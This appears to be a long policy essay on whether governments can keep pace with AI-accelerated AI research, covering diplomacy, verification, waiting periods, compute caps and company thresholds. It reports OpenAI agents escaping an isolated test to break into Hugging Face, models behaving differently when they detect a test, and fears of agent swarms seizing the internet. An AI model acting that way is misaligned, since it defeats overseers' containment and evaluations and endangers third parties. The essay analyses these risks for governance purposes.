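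In The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), Guterres says he wants an ability to govern AI that "evolves just as quickly as the technology itself". Even a year would be very fast for the United Nations. In September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which included plans for a worldwide dialogue on AI governance. Guterres launched the dialogue a year later, and UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* dates its first meeting to July 2026, about 21 months after the agreement.

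If negotiators worked as fast as the Montreal Protocol's did, they would have a text by about September 2027, within Guterres's year. If ratification also took as long as it did for the Protocol, the agreement would enter into force around the end of 2028.

The main obstacle is political. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote in September that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). While the White House holds that position, the United States would refuse a UN text even if a faster procedure produced it sooner.

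A smaller group had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

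The absence of the United States and China matters more than the number of signatures, because most frontier companies are in those two countries. But OpenAI and Anthropic can keep their promises without their government's consent. Alerts between companies could shorten the time it takes to notice a sudden acceleration of research, if the companies consider it worth an alert.

The United States and China have made more progress with each other. After a summit in Washington in September, both governments announced an alert channel for AI incidents and a November dialogue on risks, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. On 10 November, six weeks later, creating the alert channel was still on the agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI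 cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to set it up and share testing methods at the coming dialogue.

The channel would be useful after an accident like the one at OpenAI in July. About 1,200 of the company's AI agents were supposed to be taking a security test in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. If such agents broke into a Chinese company, officials in Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an American attack, and a quick message over the channel could correct them.

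The channel is less suited to warning that research is speeding up. Stan notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident, and a company that gradually doubles its pace of progress may never have one. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries develop norms for reporting early-warning indicators as well as incidents. Such norms would cover gradual changes, but governments could report only the changes that their companies had disclosed to them.

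Presidents Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November, after Beijing in May and Washington in September. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Their next meeting is due in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Four meetings in about seven months is unusually frequent, but a three-month window could still have opened and closed between the May and September meetings.

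### Why checking an agreement takes time

An agreement to limit automated AI research would need far more checking than an agreement to set up a hotline. A government that slowed its own companies would want proof that its rival had done the same, but from outside, a data centre running research agents looks much like one running a customer chatbot.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, without learning each other's secrets. It identifies six largely independent methods. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state would combine several methods so that if one failed to detect cheating, another probably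 would.

The methods would take different amounts of time to prepare. Putting security features inside chips would take years, because manufacturers have to design a new generation, produce it and sell enough of it to replace the old one. Separate devices could go into existing data centres, but engineers would still have to develop them, and both countries would have to make sure that the devices could not be fooled and did not leak secrets. A whistleblower programme could start soonest, since it needs mainly legal protection and a safe way to make contact, but it would be least reliable in countries where speaking up is dangerous.

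According to Baker and colleagues, some of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined attempts to defeat it. Suppose monitoring devices would take two years to develop and install. The time to act would then be 104 weeks instead of the four in the example, and a one-year window would be too short however fast governments noticed and decided. Work on the devices would have to start before the warning came. This research doesn't commit any country to an agreement, so governments that disagree about limits could still pay for it, as Chan and colleagues recommend.

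Older treaties also needed time to arrange inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, but the International Atomic Energy Agency settled the standard terms for those inspections only in 1971, a year after the treaty entered into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed a new organisation with its own inspectors, and officials spent four years in The Hague preparing it.

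Automated research could also make checking harder by making software more efficient. If the same research needed only a few hundred chips, it could move to sites too small for a monitoring system designed to watch thousands of chips. AI systems might help engineers design better monitoring devices, but people would still have to install them and each government would have to trust them.

### Why a rival might act first

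Waiting is dangerous for a country that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. They also warn that this prospect could prompt rivals to threaten or take pre-emptive action.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it could keep the peace, because no state would gain from a race that its rivals could stop.

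This deterrence works only if each side can see what the other is doing and has time to respond. A short window removes that time. Suppose a government believes there is a 20% chance that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead, and that it will know for certain in sixteen weeks. If the window is a year, the government can wait and act only if the danger is real, but if the window is three months, it has to decide before it knows. If it attacks then, there is an 80% chance that the rival was not about to gain a decisive lead.

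The figures are invented, but real intelligence about a rival's research might well be worse. Even after weeks inside Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for the speed-up factor, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less.

A strike on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. It might also achieve little, since the company could have copies of its models elsewhere and resume the work on other machines. The strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose requires sabotage that is effective enough to deter a race but limited enough not to start a war, and it is unclear whether any form of sabotage is both. Cyberattacks come closest, but a government with little time to decide could mistake one for the start of a larger attack.

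Countries can also act first without destroying anything. Bessent described the technological lead of American laboratories as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. Such controls show that a government will act on what a rival might later be able to do. They can also persuade the rival that it has less time to catch up.

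More openness would correct some false alarms. If a government could show that its companies were not close to automating their research, a nervous rival would have less reason to attack. But if a country reported that research at one of its companies had sped up tenfold, it would be telling its rivals that they had little time left to act, so it might report late or not at all. Governments would find it easier to agree on reporting while the indicators were still low and nobody had much to hide.

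## Rules that would act directly on the speed of research

A government can close the gap between AI research and its own response by slowing the research or by responding sooner. In the first worked example, with a speed-up factor of 4, a dangerous capability arrived six months before the law was ready. Holding the factor at 3 would close that gap, and so would passing the law in eighteen months instead of two years.

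Most of the proposals for slowing research date from the second half of 2026. In July, employees of frontier companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which gathered more than 1,300 signatures. According to Fortune (2026), the letter stated that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It did not ask for a slowdown itself. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the letter and that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark signed it. The vague wording probably helped to attract signatures, but it did not specify what anyone would have to stop doing.

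### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had convinced him that misaligned AI agents were a serious danger. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

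Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He now believes the danger could be greatly reduced if companies had an extra year or two and spent it making models safer. His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the rate of "unchecked AI progress", and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

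Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was more specific. It outlined a federal law based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. Amodei still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

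Anthropic itself will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to improve future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could get longer. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial".

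### How a waiting period works

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and the law requires a 60-day wait. Until 30 April, its staff may test the new model for safety, but they must use older models for capabilities research. They can still write code, run experiments and train the next model. If they finish that one on 1 April, its wait ends on 31 May. Because the waits overlap, after the first wait researchers get new models as often as before, but each arrives 60 days later than it would have without the rule.

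The lag matters more as research speeds up. If research runs twice as fast, a 60-day-old model is behind the newest one by 120 days of progress at the old pace. If it runs ten times as fast, the gap is 600 days. A waiting period also sets a minimum time for each cycle. Ord proves that such a minimum rules out infinite growth by a fixed date, though each cycle could still bring a large jump.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out what a law would have to specify. The developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in its training. It sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact copy, and the clock starts. The wait might begin at 10 days and rise to 90, because some faults in more capable models take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could release one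 named checkpoint early, for instance to stop a harmful model that is already causing damage.

A developer might try to avoid the rule by improving its model in many small steps, none of them significant. The proposal prevents this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, rather than with the previous checkpoint. The proposal lets developers keep training a model while they wait. A ban on training during the wait would give them a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and they could save up better methods and apply them all at once when training resumed.

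### Why six weeks of delay buys two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effects of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and that the waiting periods would postpone them for longer. In the table, the first two columns of results are Lifland's, and the last comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

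| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

If a 42-day delay sets research back by 2 or 3 days, then roughly 93% to 95% of the progress expected in those six weeks still happens, because Anthropic postponed one training run and carried on with its research. Its staff still have their current models, and they can use whatever they learn before January to improve the run when it starts. They lose the extra help that the new model would have given them if it had arrived six weeks sooner.

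A waiting period applies to every new model, so the delays add up, but the total is less than the sum of the waits because research continues with the best model that has already completed its wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate, but assumes for the sake of argument that the dangerous stretch will take six generations of models. Six waits would delay research by 84 days if all work stopped during each of them, whereas the modelled delay is 37 days.

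All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research accelerates, so Lifland's agreement with Gould and Bostock is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the 60- to 90-day wait, he generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

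The underestimate could be larger if small experiments predict the behaviour of large models poorly. Researchers would then learn many of the most important things only from frontier training runs, and postponing one would delay much of the work that depends on it. The same uncertainty made Whitfill and Wu's estimates of the compute bottleneck differ so widely. A severe bottleneck would make an explosion less likely and a training delay more effective.

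Whichever figure is right, the delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. They may still help if companies use them well. A company could complete six weeks of extra security work even if dangerous capabilities are delayed by only three days, but it could have assigned people to that work without delaying anything.

### Limits on compute and capability

A limit on computing power would slow research by restricting one of its main inputs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log everything their chips do, sort it into capabilities research and other work, and publish each category's share after an independent auditor has checked it. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. They roughly estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January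 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

A cap on AI R&D compute has a larger effect than a deployment lag because it slows the whole effort from the first day, including work that people do. A lag removes only the newest model's advantage over the previous one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates the cap as similarly good or slightly better, but favors combining the two because a lag does more in the long term.

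In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offered several other versions:

- A temporary pause on all improvements to frontier models, as a stopgap.
- A requirement to spend at least 70% of compute on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else.
- A rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research.
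- A maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

They would also have the government measure models' capabilities and adjust the compute shares accordingly, which comes close to limiting how much capabilities can grow per period. Such a limit sounds more direct than a cap on compute, but it would depend on measurements like METR's. Those varied so much with the method that a company could be well within a limit of 2 by one calculation and far over it by another.

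Safety research can also get more compute without slowing capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) presents an economic model in which the extra compute comes from customers, mostly early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point. The starting probabilities are inputs to the model, and the result depends on how much a given amount of compute improves safety. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, in which case a company could not do it just by using more chips.

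### Bans in Congress

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go further than any of these. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules. The bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this definition might cover models already on sale. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

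Two proposals target self-improving AI directly. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. In November, according to the magazine Reason, Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban is narrower than the Sanders-Casar bill because companies could still develop advanced AI by other means, but lawmakers would have to define how much help from AI counts as self-improvement.

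### Rules that speed up the response

Other proposals try to shorten the time governments need to respond and leave the pace of research alone, at least at first. IFP proposes an "if-then" system, similar to the prepared measures that Chan and colleagues recommend. Officials would decide beforehand which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and at what threshold. If a company passed the threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to serving customers or making further automation safer. Research under this system might still go much faster than it does today.

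A preset trigger saves time because the debate over how to respond happens before the emergency. It may also be easier to agree on, since someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible should expect the trigger never to go off and so has less reason to oppose it. For this reason, IFP hopes concrete thresholds will help the two camps compromise.

A trigger is useful only if the government learns that it has been met. IFP recommends that Congress require companies to be open about how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Clymer and colleagues also propose that companies quickly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks that arise from automated research. The other three minimum measures in their 2025 paper are that a company understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems, detect AI agents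 that misuse its compute, and protect its software well enough to prevent theft. Comprehension audits would be one way to check whether a company understands those details.

In the earlier example, a government had three months to act, and noticing after four weeks instead of sixteen let it act in time. The twelve weeks saved are more than the delay from a 60- to 90-day wait, which Lifland estimates would postpone full automation by roughly two months. The sixteen weeks come from a single case and the four are an assumption, but the comparison suggests that a reporting duty could gain as much time as a speed limit, with much less burden on the company.

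Emergency plans could shorten the next steps, deciding and acting. China has a general emergency system with four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how the Chinese authorities are extending it to advanced AI, and suggests using frontier companies' safety policies as a model for prevention and warning. These policies already combine tests for dangerous capabilities with measures planned in advance. American and Chinese officials could therefore prepare along similar lines without first agreeing on a treaty. IFP proposes that they use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities.

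### Whether the rules could arrive in time

Any law to slow research has to pass before research accelerates. If Congress began in January 2027 and took as long as California took with SB 53, a waiting period would apply from early 2028. If it took as long as California's two attempts together, the waiting period would apply from the end of 2028. Clark puts the probability of AI research with no human involvement by then at 60%. The reception so far does not suggest that Congress will hurry. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the response outside Anthropic to Amodei's latest proposals as chilly.

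Voluntary measures can start at once. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on companies to coordinate, writing that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Amodei adds that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

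A company can also drop a voluntary limit when it becomes expensive. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Nobody could penalise Anthropic in that way for using a new model on the thirteenth day.

Executive action is an option between passing a new law and relying on a promise. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down. There is some precedent for quick action. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune. Those controls restricted who could use finished models, however, and controlling how a company does its research would be a different task.

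Reporting duties and emergency plans are the easiest to adopt, since officials can begin some of the preparation without legislation and the rest takes little away from anyone. A preset trigger also needs a law or agreement to bind companies, but legislators can pass it while the limit is still hypothetical.

### Defining and detecting AI-driven research

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI writes code to filter data, which it has done for years. At the other, it builds its own successor, which builds another, with no person understanding the process. A ban has to draw a line between the two. Since AI already writes most of the code at frontier companies, a strict ban would prohibit everyday programming tools.

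A waiting period avoids part of this problem because it depends on the model's age rather than on how much of the work AI does. Someone still has to decide what counts as capabilities research. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only research aimed at improving future models, so a project that also has another purpose could be hard to classify. annawang's version allows only safety testing, which is easier to check but more disruptive.

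Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely either, and would rely on AI and people to classify the logs. Lifland and colleagues suggest avoiding the need for a definition by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. A company that secretly used this compute to advance capabilities would then have to publish those advances.

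All these rules fail if some compute is unmonitored. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a rule that requires waiting needs verified accounts of how companies use compute, because a company could run the new model on machines that nobody monitors. These accounts take time to build, but if companies started now, a later law would be quicker to write.

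Like Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a preset trigger must either wait for proof that comes late or risk false alarms. False alarms are more tolerable when the trigger requires extra reporting than when it halts a training run.

### Competitors abroad

Slowing down may only let a rival take the lead. This objection is stronger against a delay of several years than against one of two to five months. Lifland, who wants the longer delay, concedes that the American lead over China is nowhere near long enough to cover it. He would pause research in the United States to allow time for negotiations with China, and resume as slowly as possible if the talks failed.

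Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important lead is in hardware. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and could use it to run more automated researchers and experiments if it had to catch up. He considers one objection that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies keep theirs apart. If four companies shared the American total equally, each would still have more than twice as much as the Chinese project. The advantage would be less reassuring if export controls failed.

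A slowdown in America might also slow China somewhat. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods, so they would have less to copy. This makes a wait of 60 to 90 days look acceptable, but it doesn't prove that a slowdown has no drawbacks, and it is much weaker support for a cap that sets research back a year.

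Reporting and emergency planning hardly raise the problem, as long as companies can report confidentially. A trigger raises it only once it goes off.

### Misuse of the power, and David Sacks's objection

A government that can stop a company's research can also use that power to punish critics or help friends. Amodei would let the government block dangerous training and internal use, but wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of assessing risk is too immature. A fixed rule, such as a 60-day waiting period, leaves less room for abuse because anyone can check whether the time has passed, while an official deciding whether a model poses a 1% risk can reach almost any answer. Amodei's waiting period would lose some of this advantage if an agency could lengthen it at will.

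IFP's criteria for early policy include resistance to misuse and little downside if the danger proves small. Transparency does well on both, though a government could still demand confidential information for the wrong reasons.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes any system of government approval. In September he said that companies worried about the pace were free to slow down, and that product liability should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". In November he criticised a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 computing operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about a hundred times as much computation, so the rules would burden smaller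 developers and favour the rich laboratories that can afford to comply. Companies that ask for regulation may well know that it would have this effect.

Sacks is right about the risk, and the threshold he attacks looks too low for a law on frontier research. Lawmakers could easily raise it, or base it on a company's revenue or research spending instead. A waiting period that covered only models that advance the frontier would affect small companies least.

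His preference for liability is harder to dismiss, because it needs no new agency that a government could abuse. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation to it, so that a company that followed the rules could still be at fault. He would also leave states free to pass stricter laws, which would be an odd request if his company were trying to protect itself from regulation. Liability does give companies a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. But that reason is limited by how much they can pay, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that Amodei fears.

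## Whether the gap in time justifies a separate hazard category

If AI research does move faster than legislatures, evaluators and diplomats, governments could respond by working faster or by tightening their rules on weapons and cyberattacks, without mentioning research automation in any law. Advocates of a separate hazard category have to show that these responses would leave some of the risk unaddressed.

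### The reasons for a separate category

One reason for a separate category is that automated AI research could speed up many harms at once. Anthropic uses this reasoning in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which warns that such research alone could make every other threat on the company's list "develop very quickly", including chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by misaligned AI systems. A government with one rule for each threat would have to update all its rules at the same time, and it would have no rule for a threat that nobody had foreseen.

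The danger can also begin before a company releases anything, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. But an amendment would be enough to extend existing rules to internal use, so this risk doesn't require a new category.

Rules for single harms may also trigger too late. A company that tests each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons might find that one model falls well short of the threshold and the next is far past it. The faster research runs, the bigger the jump can be between one model and the next.

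Finally, preparation takes years. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, every frontier company have controls on its own staff, including the chief executive, and security strong enough to stop attackers with a government's resources. No company could build all that in the weeks after a worrying test result, so it would need an earlier signal, which the progress of research automation could provide.

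### How companies define the threshold

Anthropic's category covers AI systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now, the company tests systems only on AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

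The doubling of the pace of progress that METR examined is one of two ways to meet the threshold. The other is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold over some period, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the pace, there would be two such gains in the same period, or an 81-fold gain. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, so a single jump would not count. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic determined in November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build.

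Anthropic has changed the wording of its research threshold several times. According to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), it split the threshold into two levels in March 2025, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. A rewrite in February 2026 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers could not tell whether this meant doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April the company specified that it meant progress. The difference is large, since Cotra estimates that doubling progress may take about ten times the labour.

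In 2025, OpenAI published comparable thresholds in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind did so in its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company and version | Threshold based on what AI can do | Threshold based on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replaces all research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
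| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent | Critical: a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

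All three companies define their thresholds for research automation partly by how much it speeds up progress, but none relies on speed alone. Anthropic's threshold, for example, would be met if AI systems could replace its whole research staff, even if a shortage of computing power kept progress at its old pace.

The category's duties are less distinctive than its thresholds. Besides its security projects and central log, Anthropic plans systematic alignment assessments, better test attacks on its own safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. None of these slows research. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic mostly recommends the same measures it already recommends for weapons and misaligned systems, but to a higher standard. This supports the sceptics, because a government could raise those standards without creating a separate category.

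Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company would halt development at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind committed to reviewing the safety case for large-scale internal use as well as for public release. Anthropic may add something similar. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap treats the speed of research as a separate policy question, alongside safeguards for specific models.

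### Whether fast research leads to fast harm

The argument from speed depends on the assumption that a dangerous capability soon becomes a danger to the public. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question this assumption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do, which is slowly. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years.

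Narayanan and Kapoor had made a fuller version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. If they are right, making AI research ten times faster would not make hospitals or power stations change ten times faster, and their regulators would have much more time than dividing *D* by *s* suggests. Chan and colleagues partly agree, conceding that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, new supply chains and compliance with regulations all take time.

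Harms differ in how much they depend on wide adoption. AI can cause mass unemployment only if thousands of employers reorganise their work around it, whereas a cyberattack needs only one attacker. In May 2017 the WannaCry program spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days, encrypting files and demanding a ransom from victims who had not chosen to use it. Losing control of internal AI agents would likewise require only one company to adopt them, and an AI company is likely to adopt its own models faster than anyone else.

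WannaCry also shows that slow adoption can increase harm instead of limiting it. Microsoft had released an update that fixed the flaw 59 days before the attack, but many organisations, including British hospitals, had not protected their machines. Their slowness delayed the defence without delaying the attack, so for this kind of harm, the bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe make fast research more dangerous.

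They would hardly be surprised, since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They concede that slowing change can provide valuable time. Their case is therefore stronger against slowing AI research than against the fear that motivates it, since a government that accepted their case would put more effort into protecting hospitals' computers and less into controlling the pace of research at Anthropic.

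### Whether defences speed up too

The COVID-19 pandemic illustrates Chan and colleagues' contrast between viruses and vaccines. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The American regulator authorised it 340 days later. Even if AI had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have saved only two days. AI might also shorten the trials, for instance by replacing some tests with simulations, an idea Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to investigate. An attacker has slow steps too, because somebody has to make the virus, but once released, the virus spreads by itself.

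Even in cybersecurity, Chan and colleagues add in a note, human procedures could slow the defenders. A simple calculation shows when that matters. Suppose attackers and defenders learn of a software flaw on the same day. Each side has some work that AI makes *k* times as fast, such as analysing code, and other work that stays as slow as before, such as getting organisations to install an update. Then:

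days exposed = (defenders' other work − attackers' other work) + (defenders' AI-assisted work − attackers' AI-assisted work) / *k*

In the table, which uses invented figures, the attackers always need 30 days of AI-assisted work and 1 day of other work.

| Situation | Defenders' AI-assisted work | Defenders' other work | Exposure at the old speed | Exposure with AI-assisted work ten times as fast |
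|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy repair, slow installation | 10 days | 60 days | 39 days | 57 days |
| Difficult repair, slow installation | 90 days | 60 days | 119 days | 65 days |
| Easy repair, automatic updates | 10 days | 2 days | None, with 19 days to spare | None, with 1 day to spare |

Faster AI helps whichever side has more of the work that AI can speed up. That is the attackers in the first case, where the period of exposure gets longer, and the defenders in the second. As *k* grows, the result increasingly depends on installation. In the third case, automatic updates keep the defenders ahead, though their margin almost disappears. A government could therefore do a lot to protect hospitals from faster attacks by shortening installation times, and it would not need a law on AI research to do so.

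The order in which abilities arrive also matters. Chan and colleagues worry that models able to help with biological weapons could appear before adequate safeguards against misuse. They suggest that governments speed up safety research and beneficial uses of AI with tax incentives, prizes, grants of computing power or advance promises to buy products.

### Capabilities research and alignment research

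Alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, is itself a defence, and Lermen argues that it will speed up less than research on capabilities. Capabilities researchers can work to improve scores on tests such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The best published model solved about 20% of them when the test came out in 2024, and several models passed 85% by early 2026. Alignment researchers work on qualities such as honesty and willingness to accept correction, which are much harder to score.

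Models can also detect a test and behave differently during it. In Anthropic's tests, only about 1% of Mythos Preview's transcripts mentioned being tested, but researchers found signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity in 29%. If a model detected the test, a high score for good behaviour is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Some alignment work has usable scores. Chan and colleagues cite an April 2026 project in which autonomous AI systems beat human experts at a safety research problem. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives a reason to expect more such results, since much alignment work is experimental, as in other sciences, and people have a good record of judging experiments. Its author is more worried about conceptual research. Lermen's examples of such research include how to define a system's willingness to accept correction, and what the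 system should do when the people it serves give it conflicting instructions. An automated laboratory could make quick progress on experiments and still leave these questions open.

Automated alignment research could also mislead people even when no AI system is trying to. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many tasks in the field have no clear criteria for success and that human judgement on them is systematically flawed. AI-written safety research could therefore contain errors that nobody notices. Even correct results could be combined into an overconfident safety assessment, which might lead a company to release a dangerous model.

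Suppose automation makes capabilities research ten times as fast and alignment research three times as fast. Each year would then bring ten years' worth of new capabilities at today's pace but only three years' worth of work on controlling them, so safety researchers would fall behind even though they were getting more done. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ratio.

### AI help for government

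The EU's AI Act gives an idea of how much time governments could save by using AI themselves. AI could plausibly do much of the drafting, legal checking and translation. If those stages had taken no time, most of the Act's rules would have applied 57 months after the White Paper instead of 78. Negotiation and the notice given to companies account for those 57 months.

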